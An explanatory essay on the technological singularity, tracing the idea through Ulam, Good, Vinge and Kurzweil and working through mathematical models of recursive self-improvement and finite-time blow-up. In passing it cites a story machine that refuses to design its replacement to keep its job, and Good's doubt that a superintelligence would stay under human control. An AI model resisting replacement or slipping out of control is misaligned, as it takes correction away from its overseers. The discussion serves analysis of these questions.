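# Can anything be said about what lies beyond a technological singularity?

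## Where does the idea of a technological singularity come from?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, breaks with all earlier history. In most versions, the break comes when machines take over the design of machines. Each generation then builds a more capable successor, and people fall behind. Writers disagree about what would make such a point "singular". Some hold that no meaningful period follows it, or that nobody can now know anything about such a period. The idea took shape between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly in the work of mathematicians, one of whom also wrote science fiction.

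### Von Neumann's remark

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend von Neumann, a fellow mathematician who helped found game theory and the theory of computing. They discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. Ulam wrote that this progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue."

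The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though it is often quoted as von Neumann's own words. Ulam published it a year after von Neumann's death and gives no date for the conversation. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and its wording is more guarded than later uses of it suggest. Ulam writes that progress gives the *appearance* of approaching a singularity, which leaves open whether there is one to reach. He also writes that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue, which is compatible with human affairs of some other kind going on afterwards.

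"Essential singularity" is a technical term that both men would have used with care. In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, it means a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0, because the function takes every value except 0 infinitely often in any neighbourhood of zero, however small. A page later, Ulam remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. A function cannot be extended in this way to an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two passages, so it would be rash to read a theory of prediction into them. He reports that von Neumann was mostly right about the events leading to the Second World War, but wrong to expect another calamity almost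 immediately after it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The mechanism came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a sufficiently capable machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He added that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

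Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how machine intelligence could increase in stages. The first step was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably then build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant that science would advance far faster than ever before, but not infinitely fast. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

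Later writers nearly always cite the version by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it can improve on its own design.
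4. The improved machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats.
5. Human intelligence ends up far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good goes straight from machines that design better machines to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow, without stating that the process has to repeat. This is the weak step in his argument. If a better machine is possible, his definition guarantees one improvement on the human design, but not that the next improvement will be as large or arrive as soon.

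Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely average intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. This reply widens his argument, because a single machine that keeps altering itself could then produce the intelligence explosion without a line of successors.

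Good made the claim about the last invention only on the condition that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he was not sure that it would be. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but said it was uncertain whether the sign was positive or negative.

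Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". The forecast was wrong, but the word "unimaginable" is more relevant here, as is an aside in his introduction. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Doubt about predicting what follows an intelligence explosion is thus as old as the argument that one will happen, though Good did not develop it.

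Writers now use separate terms for ideas that Good combined. *Superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. It is close to Good's ultraintelligence, except that it need not be a machine. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that makes capability escalate rapidly. Recursive self-improvement need not produce an intelligence explosion, since AI systems might help to build their successors for decades with each generation only slightly better than the one before.

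### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2001 interview in which he dates his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that once a machine matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He said he looked for precursors only when he prepared a talk ten years later, so von Neumann may be a precedent for the term rather than its source.

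Vinge followed in January 1983 with a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. Physicists call the centre of a black hole a singularity. According to general relativity, density there grows without limit and the known laws can no longer predict what happens. No signal can escape from inside the event horizon, the boundary around the singularity. The Long Now Foundation credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events.

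His complaint in *Omni* was partly professional. He thought writers could no longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

Vinge made the full statement ten years later, as a keynote speaker at a symposium in Ohio in March 1993. According to NASA's *Vision 21*, the record of the event, the symposium was meant to encourage thinking about the science needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge said he expected superhuman intelligence to be created within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward.

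In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. Vinge suspected that enhancing people would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

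The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes from 2003, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still found that range reasonable.

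Vinge's case for a sharp break rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He calls a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and distinguishes it from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering the strong form.

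Vinge thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Good, in his view, had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but left out its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge's discussion of science-fiction writers bears most directly on what, if anything, lies beyond a singularity. He reports that writers who tried to extrapolate seriously increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the "unknowable" in the near future. Even an interplanetary empire, let alone a galactic one, seemed to belong to a post-human age. Their testimony deserves some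 weight because they think about the future for a living. But it doesn't establish that nothing can be known about what comes after a singularity, since novelists need characters and plots that readers can follow, and a forecaster needs much less.

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, Vinge said he had chosen the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet in his 1993 essay he had described minds beyond it that would communicate at very high bandwidth, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He also wondered which notions of ethics would still apply to them. By 1998 he was claiming only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

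Vinge did not regard the singularity as certain. In the failure scenario in his 1993 essay, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the increasingly complex design work, and the world settles into a golden age in which progress has ended. In his 2003 notes he added what he considered the strongest argument against a singularity, that programmers might never learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought only a soft takeoff left much room for planning and experiment.

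### The 1998 debate and after

By the late 1990s, people interested in the future often discussed the singularity, but the economist Robin Hanson thought these conversations wandered too much to test the idea. In response, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). His announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), limited each person to 1,500 words. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited, but none of them contributed.

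The thirteen commentators were the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Hanson himself, and Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge then wrote a reply. From 6 to 20 September 1998, he, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join debated the matter on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Hanson left readers to judge how well the exchange had worked. It remains unusually useful because the critics addressed Vinge's definite claims and he answered them.

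The wider public mostly met the term through the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. Kurzweil emphasized long-run exponential trends, especially in the price of computing, and people merging with their machines. He set the date at 2045. In his account, growth stays finite and looks like a rupture only to unenhanced minds, which makes his singularity much less forbidding than Vinge's wall. By 2011, a *New Yorker* writer could mention Kurzweil and "the Singularity" in an article about a computer winning a television quiz, in a passage quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction.

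In late 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, though people still direct much of the work, so recursive self-improvement has at least partly begun. Vinge's window has four years left. Companies and governments now have to decide how fast to let the process go, and that decision depends partly on whether they can foresee anything about where it leads.

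## What exactly is claimed when people say nothing lies beyond it?

People who say that nothing lies beyond a technological singularity can mean at least four different things:

1. No period follows. History stops, and a single later event would prove the claim wrong.
2. A period follows, but people living now can know nothing about it. One informative statement about that period, made in advance and for good reasons, would prove this wrong.
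3. People can know some things about the period but cannot understand it. The test is whether a person could follow an explanation of what the new minds are doing, given a patient teacher and plenty of time.
4. Present-day concepts, "intelligence" among them, no longer apply. The test is whether a question such as "Is this thing intelligent?" still has an answer, even one that nobody knows.

The *unknowability claim* is that people now can know nothing about the period beyond the singularity. The *no-other-side claim* is that no meaningful period lies beyond it. Because "meaningful" is ambiguous, the second claim could mean that there is no such period at all, or that there is one but words like "history" and "progress" no longer apply to it.

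These four claims differ in kind, not just in degree of doubt. Someone who believes that history stops claims to know exactly what the future contains. People and animals can also predict things they do not understand. A cat, for example, learns that the sound of a tin-opener means food without knowing what a tin is. If people could predict superintelligent machines even to that extent, the unknowability claim would be false, though the machines might remain incomprehensible.

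### From fast to inconceivable

People can easily start with a modest claim and end with a much stronger one. The website Nanotechnology Now quotes a definition by Anders Sandberg, a commentator in the 1998 debate. He describes a point or short period when humanity's self-guided development "accelerates enormously", powered by AI and other technologies, "so that nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived".

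The definition uses "so that" to present the limits of imagination as a consequence of speed, but speed alone doesn't have this effect. If progress ran a thousand times faster, whatever a forecaster expected in a thousand years would arrive in one, and the forecaster would know no more or less about it. The conclusion needs another premise, such as that the new minds would do things no human could think of. A careless reader may also overlook the word "reliably" and mistake the claim that the future is hard to picture for a claim that it contains nothing to picture.

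Sandberg himself did not go that far. In July 1997 Mitchell Porter, another of the later commentators, asked a mailing list what might *not* have changed after a singularity. Sandberg replied in *Re: After the Singularity* (1997) that the laws of physics were unlikely to change. He added that conservation laws seem to imply limits, so there would probably be scarcity, and some kind of economics might still apply.

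### Three ways of sorting the claims

In a comment in the 1998 debate, Nick Bostrom separated three things that people call "the singularity". More and Vita-More (2013) reprint his comment in *The Transhumanist Reader*, along with one in which Damien Broderick reports a different threefold division by Sandberg. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a "strong claim". The table gives the strong claims.

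| Who | Category | What it asserts | Bearing on the four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Verticality | Technology develops at an extremely high speed | None |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | Someone creates superhuman AI | None by itself, though it is the usual reason for the other claims |
| Bostrom | Unpredictability | Beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce from physics | The unknowability claim, with one exception |
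| Sandberg | Transcension | People turn into something completely different and unknowable | The unknowability claim, and perhaps the failure of present concepts |
| Sandberg | Inflexion point | Progress passes its fastest point and begins to slow | Contradicts the claim that no period follows |
| Sandberg | Prediction horizon | Events become too strange for people to predict or understand much | Weaker versions of the unknowability claim and of the claim that people cannot understand the period |
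| Yudkowsky | Accelerating change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Contradicts the unknowability claim |
| Yudkowsky | Event horizon | Only a mind at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman mind would do | The unknowability claim |
| Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and superintelligence arrives before the process hits physical limits | Contradicts the claim that no period follows |

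None of these categories amounts to the claim that no period follows. A longer list in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) comes closer. It includes "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time, but Sandberg comments that few people, if any, find this plausible. He allows one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which the universe collapses into a final singularity where the amount of information becomes infinite. The collapse takes a finite time by a physical clock but an infinite time for the minds inside it. Sandberg notes that there is "literally no 'after'". This is the one clear example of an ending, and nobody would ever experience it. The theory also requires a collapsing universe, but since 1998 astronomers have had evidence that the universe's expansion is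 speeding up.

Bostrom stressed that Unpredictability is a strong claim, since it holds that knowledge of the period is impossible to get, not just that nobody has it yet. He doubted that it was true and thought it unfortunate that some people had made it a defining feature of the singularity. He also couldn't tell which of his three categories belonged to Vinge's definition. If superhuman machines arrived and technology raced ahead, but the world afterwards turned out to be fairly predictable, Bostrom considered it a purely verbal question whether there had been a singularity. Vinge replied only that he saw Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

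The choice of definition does matter in one respect. If unpredictability is part of the definition, nobody can ever discover that the world after a singularity is predictable, because a predictable world would only show that there hadn't been a singularity. The claim that the world after a singularity is unpredictable was meant to describe the future, but it becomes true by definition, and the interesting question is then whether anything will ever meet the definition.

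According to Broderick, Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of his three versions because people who accept it tend to stop asking questions, much as believers do when they attribute an event to the will of God. The transcension is easy to confuse with the prediction horizon, but Broderick said that any likeness between them is a side effect of human ignorance. A transcension is a change in the minds themselves, whereas a prediction horizon depends on who is predicting.

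Yudkowsky found that the core claims of his three schools support one another and that the strong claims tend to conflict. One can consistently believe that change is speeding up, that greater intelligence will produce still greater intelligence, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. But anyone who extends present computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other strong claims. The event-horizon school says such predictions are impossible, and the intelligence-explosion school expects the assumed pace to break down.

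The argument for the event-horizon school comes from chess. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, would move next, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This is a good reason to think people can't predict a superior mind's particular choices. It falls well short of showing that nothing can be known about what lies beyond a singularity, since even a beginner knows that Deep Blue will move its bishops diagonally.

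Yudkowsky complained that people mix the schools together into "Singularity paste", and they still do. A commenter on a newsletter post by the technology writer Kevin Kelly admits to confusing the singularity, as a horizon-like transition, with the intelligence explosion that might cause it.

### Singularities and event horizons

The physics metaphor has caused a good deal of this confusion, because people mix up two features of black holes. In general relativity, a singularity is an edge of spacetime where the paths of particles and light rays end, so it has no other side. The event horizon does have another side. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre. Someone falling in crosses it in a finite time by their own watch, then reaches the singularity within about fifteen millionths of a second. An observer who stays outside sees the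 falling person slow down and fade just short of the horizon, but never sees them cross it.

In the coordinates physicists first used for black holes, the equations went to infinity at both the horizon and the centre. Physicists took decades to agree that the infinity at the horizon came from the coordinates. A writer for Science 2.0 compares the confusion in talk about the future to this episode, and separates an "infinite singularity" from a "horizon singularity". In an infinite singularity, something measurable, such as computing speed, really becomes infinite. An infinity that appears only because someone has redefined the quantities doesn't count.

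Only a true singularity would support the claim that no period follows. In 1983, Vinge compared the change to the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole, which is the singularity itself. But he went on to describe minds that merge and copy parts of themselves, and these would have to exist after the change. His "opaque wall" fits an event horizon better.

Kurzweil's claim requires only a horizon, and one that only partly limits what we can know about the other side. A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, suggests renaming his singularity an event horizon. To a fixed observer outside, the horizon looks like a singularity, while to someone falling in it always seems to be further down. This fits Kurzweil's view that only unenhanced minds will see a rupture. People who merge with their machines might not notice any particular moment of crossing. Kurzweil also uses the horizon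 image in *The Singularity Is Near*. He thinks people can reason about the singularity in the same way that physicists have worked out a lot about black holes without entering one.

*The technological singularity definition* (2016) also uses the image of the horizon, and gives it two properties, that nobody outside can see in and that nothing inside can get out. It treats the arrival of superintelligence as a similar point, a discontinuity in both the "ontological and epistemological" account of human existence, meaning the account of what exists and of what people can know. But in history the two properties are independent, so a change can be irreversible and still easy to foresee. Farming may have been a point of no return once populations had grown too large to live by hunting, yet that did not make farming societies incomprehensible.

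People can still infer things about what lies beyond a horizon, even though it blocks signals. Astronomers can measure a black hole's mass and spin from outside, and general relativity lets them calculate what would happen to someone who fell in. People also receive no signals from the future, but they plan for next week because they expect their models of the world to keep working. A technological singularity would hide the future in some special way only if those models stopped working.

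This is close to what Vinge meant by the term when his critics pressed him. In his 1998 reply, he described a singularity as a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is necessary. He said more than once that he did not mean that anything becomes infinite. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) repeated that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some kind of regularity is lost, with or without an infinity. A simple case is the function |x|, the distance of a number from zero. Its graph has a sharp corner at x = 0, where the slope has no value, but the line continues on the other side. A person who had seen only the left half would predict the right half wrongly by relying on the old slope, and a better theory could correct this mistake.

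Vinge's explanation therefore implies that something lies beyond the singularity, but leaves open how much people can know about it. In the same talk he called what lies beyond "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He was comparing it with earlier periods, not claiming total ignorance. In 1998 he had defended the mild version of his claim as very credible, but said his intuition still favoured the strong version, though he admitted he had no decisive argument for it.

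A third physical model is older than the black hole. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* takes it from the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" at which a tiny cause has a huge effect, such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside. At such a point between two valleys, nobody can predict which way things will go, because a deviation too small to measure decides it. But anyone can survey both valleys in advance. If a technological singularity were like this, people might be able to describe the possible outcomes quite well and still have no idea which one to expect, and the unknowability claim would then be false. Transpolitica concludes that people should act before the process passes beyond their influence.

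### Should people drop the concept?

Because "singularity" has so many meanings, some critics would rather drop the concept. A 2023 philosophical argument for doing so is a trilemma aimed at people who think a singularity is likely soon and want to prepare for it. According to the argument, their talk of a singularity must be literal, metaphorical or nonsensical, and all three options are bad.

Taken literally, a singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/x does at x = 0. Such points occur in theories but probably never in nature. For example, if the speed of water circling a drain is modelled as c/r, where c is a constant and r is the distance from the centre, it becomes infinite at the centre, though no real water moves infinitely fast.

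In the metaphorical sense, a singularity is a huge transformation brought on by technology. The usual evidence for it is exponential growth, such as the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. But the early part of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, looks much the same, so the data are no better evidence for a singularity than for an ordinary slowdown.

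If the concept has neither kind of sense, claims about it are meaningless. The argument's conclusion is *eliminativism*, the view that people should give up the concept and work on real problems instead.

The trilemma depends on there being no position between the literal and the metaphorical, but the philosopher David Chalmers appears to hold one. In 2010 he described how machines might pass every finite level of speed and intelligence within a fixed time if each generation improved on the last in the same way. He accepted that the laws of physics would prevent this, but thought that machines might still go far beyond human level in a short time before reaching any limit, and that this would be important enough. The 2023 reply is that the infinite point will never happen and that, if he means something less, he faces the objection about the data.

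Chalmers could answer that he is talking only about the climb towards the infinite point, not the point itself. The drain shows why this is reasonable. The infinite speed at the centre is an artefact of the formula, but water in a real whirlpool does speed up as it nears the middle, as the formula implies. Closer in, friction and other things the formula leaves out keep the speed finite. Sandberg makes the same point about gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, which mark the limits of the theories but are no reason to distrust them elsewhere. He thinks the plausibility of a growth model depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on whether it breaks down at some future date.

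The objection about the data doesn't settle the matter either, because it works against someone who expects exponential growth to continue for ever, and Chalmers doesn't. He can accept that the curve is logistic. His position depends on how far the ceiling lies above human ability and how quickly machines approach it, and the early part of a logistic curve is a poor guide to both. This leaves his position unproven but not incoherent.

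The drawback of the middle position is that Chalmers gives up the infinite point, and only a singularity with an infinite point has nothing beyond it. Machines that improve quickly and then reach a physical limit will still exist afterwards.

Eliminativism also leaves much of the question in place. Under the 2023 argument, people may still build machines of superhuman intelligence, whether or not the concept survives. Anyone can then ask, without using the word "singularity", what people could know or understand about the period after such machines arrive. Vinge might not have minded losing the word. He told Peter McCluskey, another of the 1998 commentators, that its greatest weakness was that it suggested something becomes infinite. Vinge liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", though he noted that it could make people think of religion.

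## Can self-improvement reach infinity in a finite time?

Self-improvement can reach infinity in a finite time in a mathematical model. Suppose that AI systems have taken over the design of computers, and that they need two years to produce one that runs twice as fast. They then move onto the new computer and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years. This sum is 4, because each term covers half of the remaining distance to 4. By the end of the fourth year, the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

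This is a *finite-time singularity*, meaning that a quantity in a model passes every finite value before a fixed date, t*. Here t* is four years. The arithmetic is correct, so any doubt must be about the assumptions, especially that the doublings can keep getting shorter forever.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this argument the *speed explosion*. It is independent of the intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, but he also combines the two. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. This timetable is absurd even for a tenfold increase in intelligence, which takes 25 generations. The 25th arrives less than four seconds before the four years are up, and the 24th has less than four seconds to design,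 build and switch it on.

The series that starts with two years comes from Yudkowsky, who argued in 1996 that computing power doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them, and would therefore become infinite four years after AI researchers match human ones. Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the two subjective years. The second objection is more damaging, because past doublings also depended on new factories, bigger budgets and more engineers, and doubling the speed at which designers think does not double the speed at which a factory is built.

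Two years later Yudkowsky agreed that the scenario was not plausible, and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. In *Singularity Analysis*, from the same year, Yudkowsky (1998) left open whether self-improvement would continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

Writers often trace the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose model was different and more careful. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses two linked equations, in which c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending R a year on AI makes the community grow at the rate Rx. The community in turn lowers the cost of computing, which halves every four years at the community's starting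 size and every two years at twice that size.

For any positive amount of spending, c becomes infinite at a finite date. If R is 1, which at starting prices is enough to add the equivalent of the whole human community each year, Solomonoff put that date 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that spending, it was 11 years away, and with a hundredth, it was 21.5 years away, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

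He did not believe in the infinity. An infinity in science, he wrote, usually means that the equations stop being valid near it. He still thought that a community at least 100 times larger was very likely within the 11 years.

### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Many later models use a single equation for smooth growth. Let A be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and let dA/dt be the rate at which A rises. Then

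dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes the feedback, or how much faster A rises when A is larger. Doubling A doubles the rate of progress if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how recursive self-improvement might proceed for each value of r. When r is negative, progress slows as A rises. When r is 0, there is no feedback and A rises in a straight line. When r is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up, but growth is slower than exponential. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When r is above 1, growth is *hyperbolic*, with doubling times shrinking so quickly that A goes to infinity at a finite time t*.

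The table shows A over four years for three values of r, when A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.6 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

For the first year the three columns are hard to tell apart. To find the last column, divide both sides of dA/dt = 0.5A^1.5 by A^1.5 and integrate from the starting point. The result is 2 − 2/√A = t/2, which rearranges to

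A = (1 − t/4)^−2

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 4, so A grows without limit as t approaches 4. The first three doublings take about 1.17, 0.83 and 0.59 years, each 71% as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doubling times adds up to four years. In Yudkowsky's series each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to r = 2.

When A starts at 1, the general formula is t* = 1/(k(r − 1)). An exponent barely above 1 therefore still produces an infinity, but much later. With k still at 0.5, the infinity is 20 years away if r is 1.1 and 200 years away if r is 1.01. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a version of this formula as an upper bound. If capability always grows at least as fast as the equation requires, it becomes infinite no later than t*. If r is 1 or less and k stays below some fixed limit,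 capability never becomes infinite.

The value of r for real AI research is an empirical question and is disputed, but in some economists' models it could exceed 1 even if ideas keep getting harder to find. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate one another's work, and β is positive because people use up the easy ideas first. If L stays fixed, growth is slower than exponential. But if the researchers are AI systems and A is their efficiency, each improvement lets the same hardware run more of them. L then rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

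Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour, since A measures how cheaply the AI researchers run and leaves out gains in their intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

With a power of A on the right-hand side, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive, and works out how long the climb to infinity takes. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

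t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value of A up to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite number, A reaches infinity at that time; otherwise it never does. Ord calls convergence the *blow-up condition*, and Anbar Jafari and colleagues independently use the same test. In the example with r = 1.5, the integral is exactly 4. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so A never reaches infinity.

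The equation dA/dt = A log A falls between these cases. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, A squares every 0.69 years, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A eventually outgrows every exponential, but there is no finite time t* at which it becomes infinite. This is because the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n of a year, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit.

Such an equation could describe real research. If A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A, their combined output is proportional to A log A. Ord later found that Kurzweil had made the same argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

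In smooth models, the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. A growth rate of dA/dt = A log A produces no singularity, even when multiplied by log(log A), but squaring the logarithm in A log A does produce one. Singular curves also vary in shape. If dA/dt = e^A, with time measured in years and A starting at 0, A becomes infinite after one year, but half a minute before then it is only about 14.

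### The time each round takes

All these equations assume that an improvement feeds back into further progress at once. In practice, somebody has to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one round of self-improvement the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also has a generation time, but the rounds are so short that the howl sounds continuous. For AI, a round can take months or years.

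If improvements arrive in separate rounds at fixed intervals, capability A cannot reach infinity in a finite time. Take the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose that improvements arrive once a year, and that each round adds A² to A. The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. A is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit into a finite time and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true for any other function f(A), however steep, as long as the time between rounds stays fixed.

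For a singularity, the rounds themselves have to get shorter, as they do in the speed explosion. Ord proves that a finite-time singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can finish infinitely many ever-shorter stages.
2. The gains add up to an infinite total. He calls this the *boundlessness condition*.

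If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some finite level no matter how many generations there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date and carry A past every finite level.

A singularity requires the rounds of improvement to take a finite total time and the gains in capability, A, to add up to infinity. Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast, but the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 101 years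 and the gains add up to infinity, so A has a singularity.

Moravec had come close to this result in 1999 and 2003. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the total is infinite. If it is n² times as fast, they are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and the total is about 3.3 years. The total can therefore be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation, though speed must still grow without limit.

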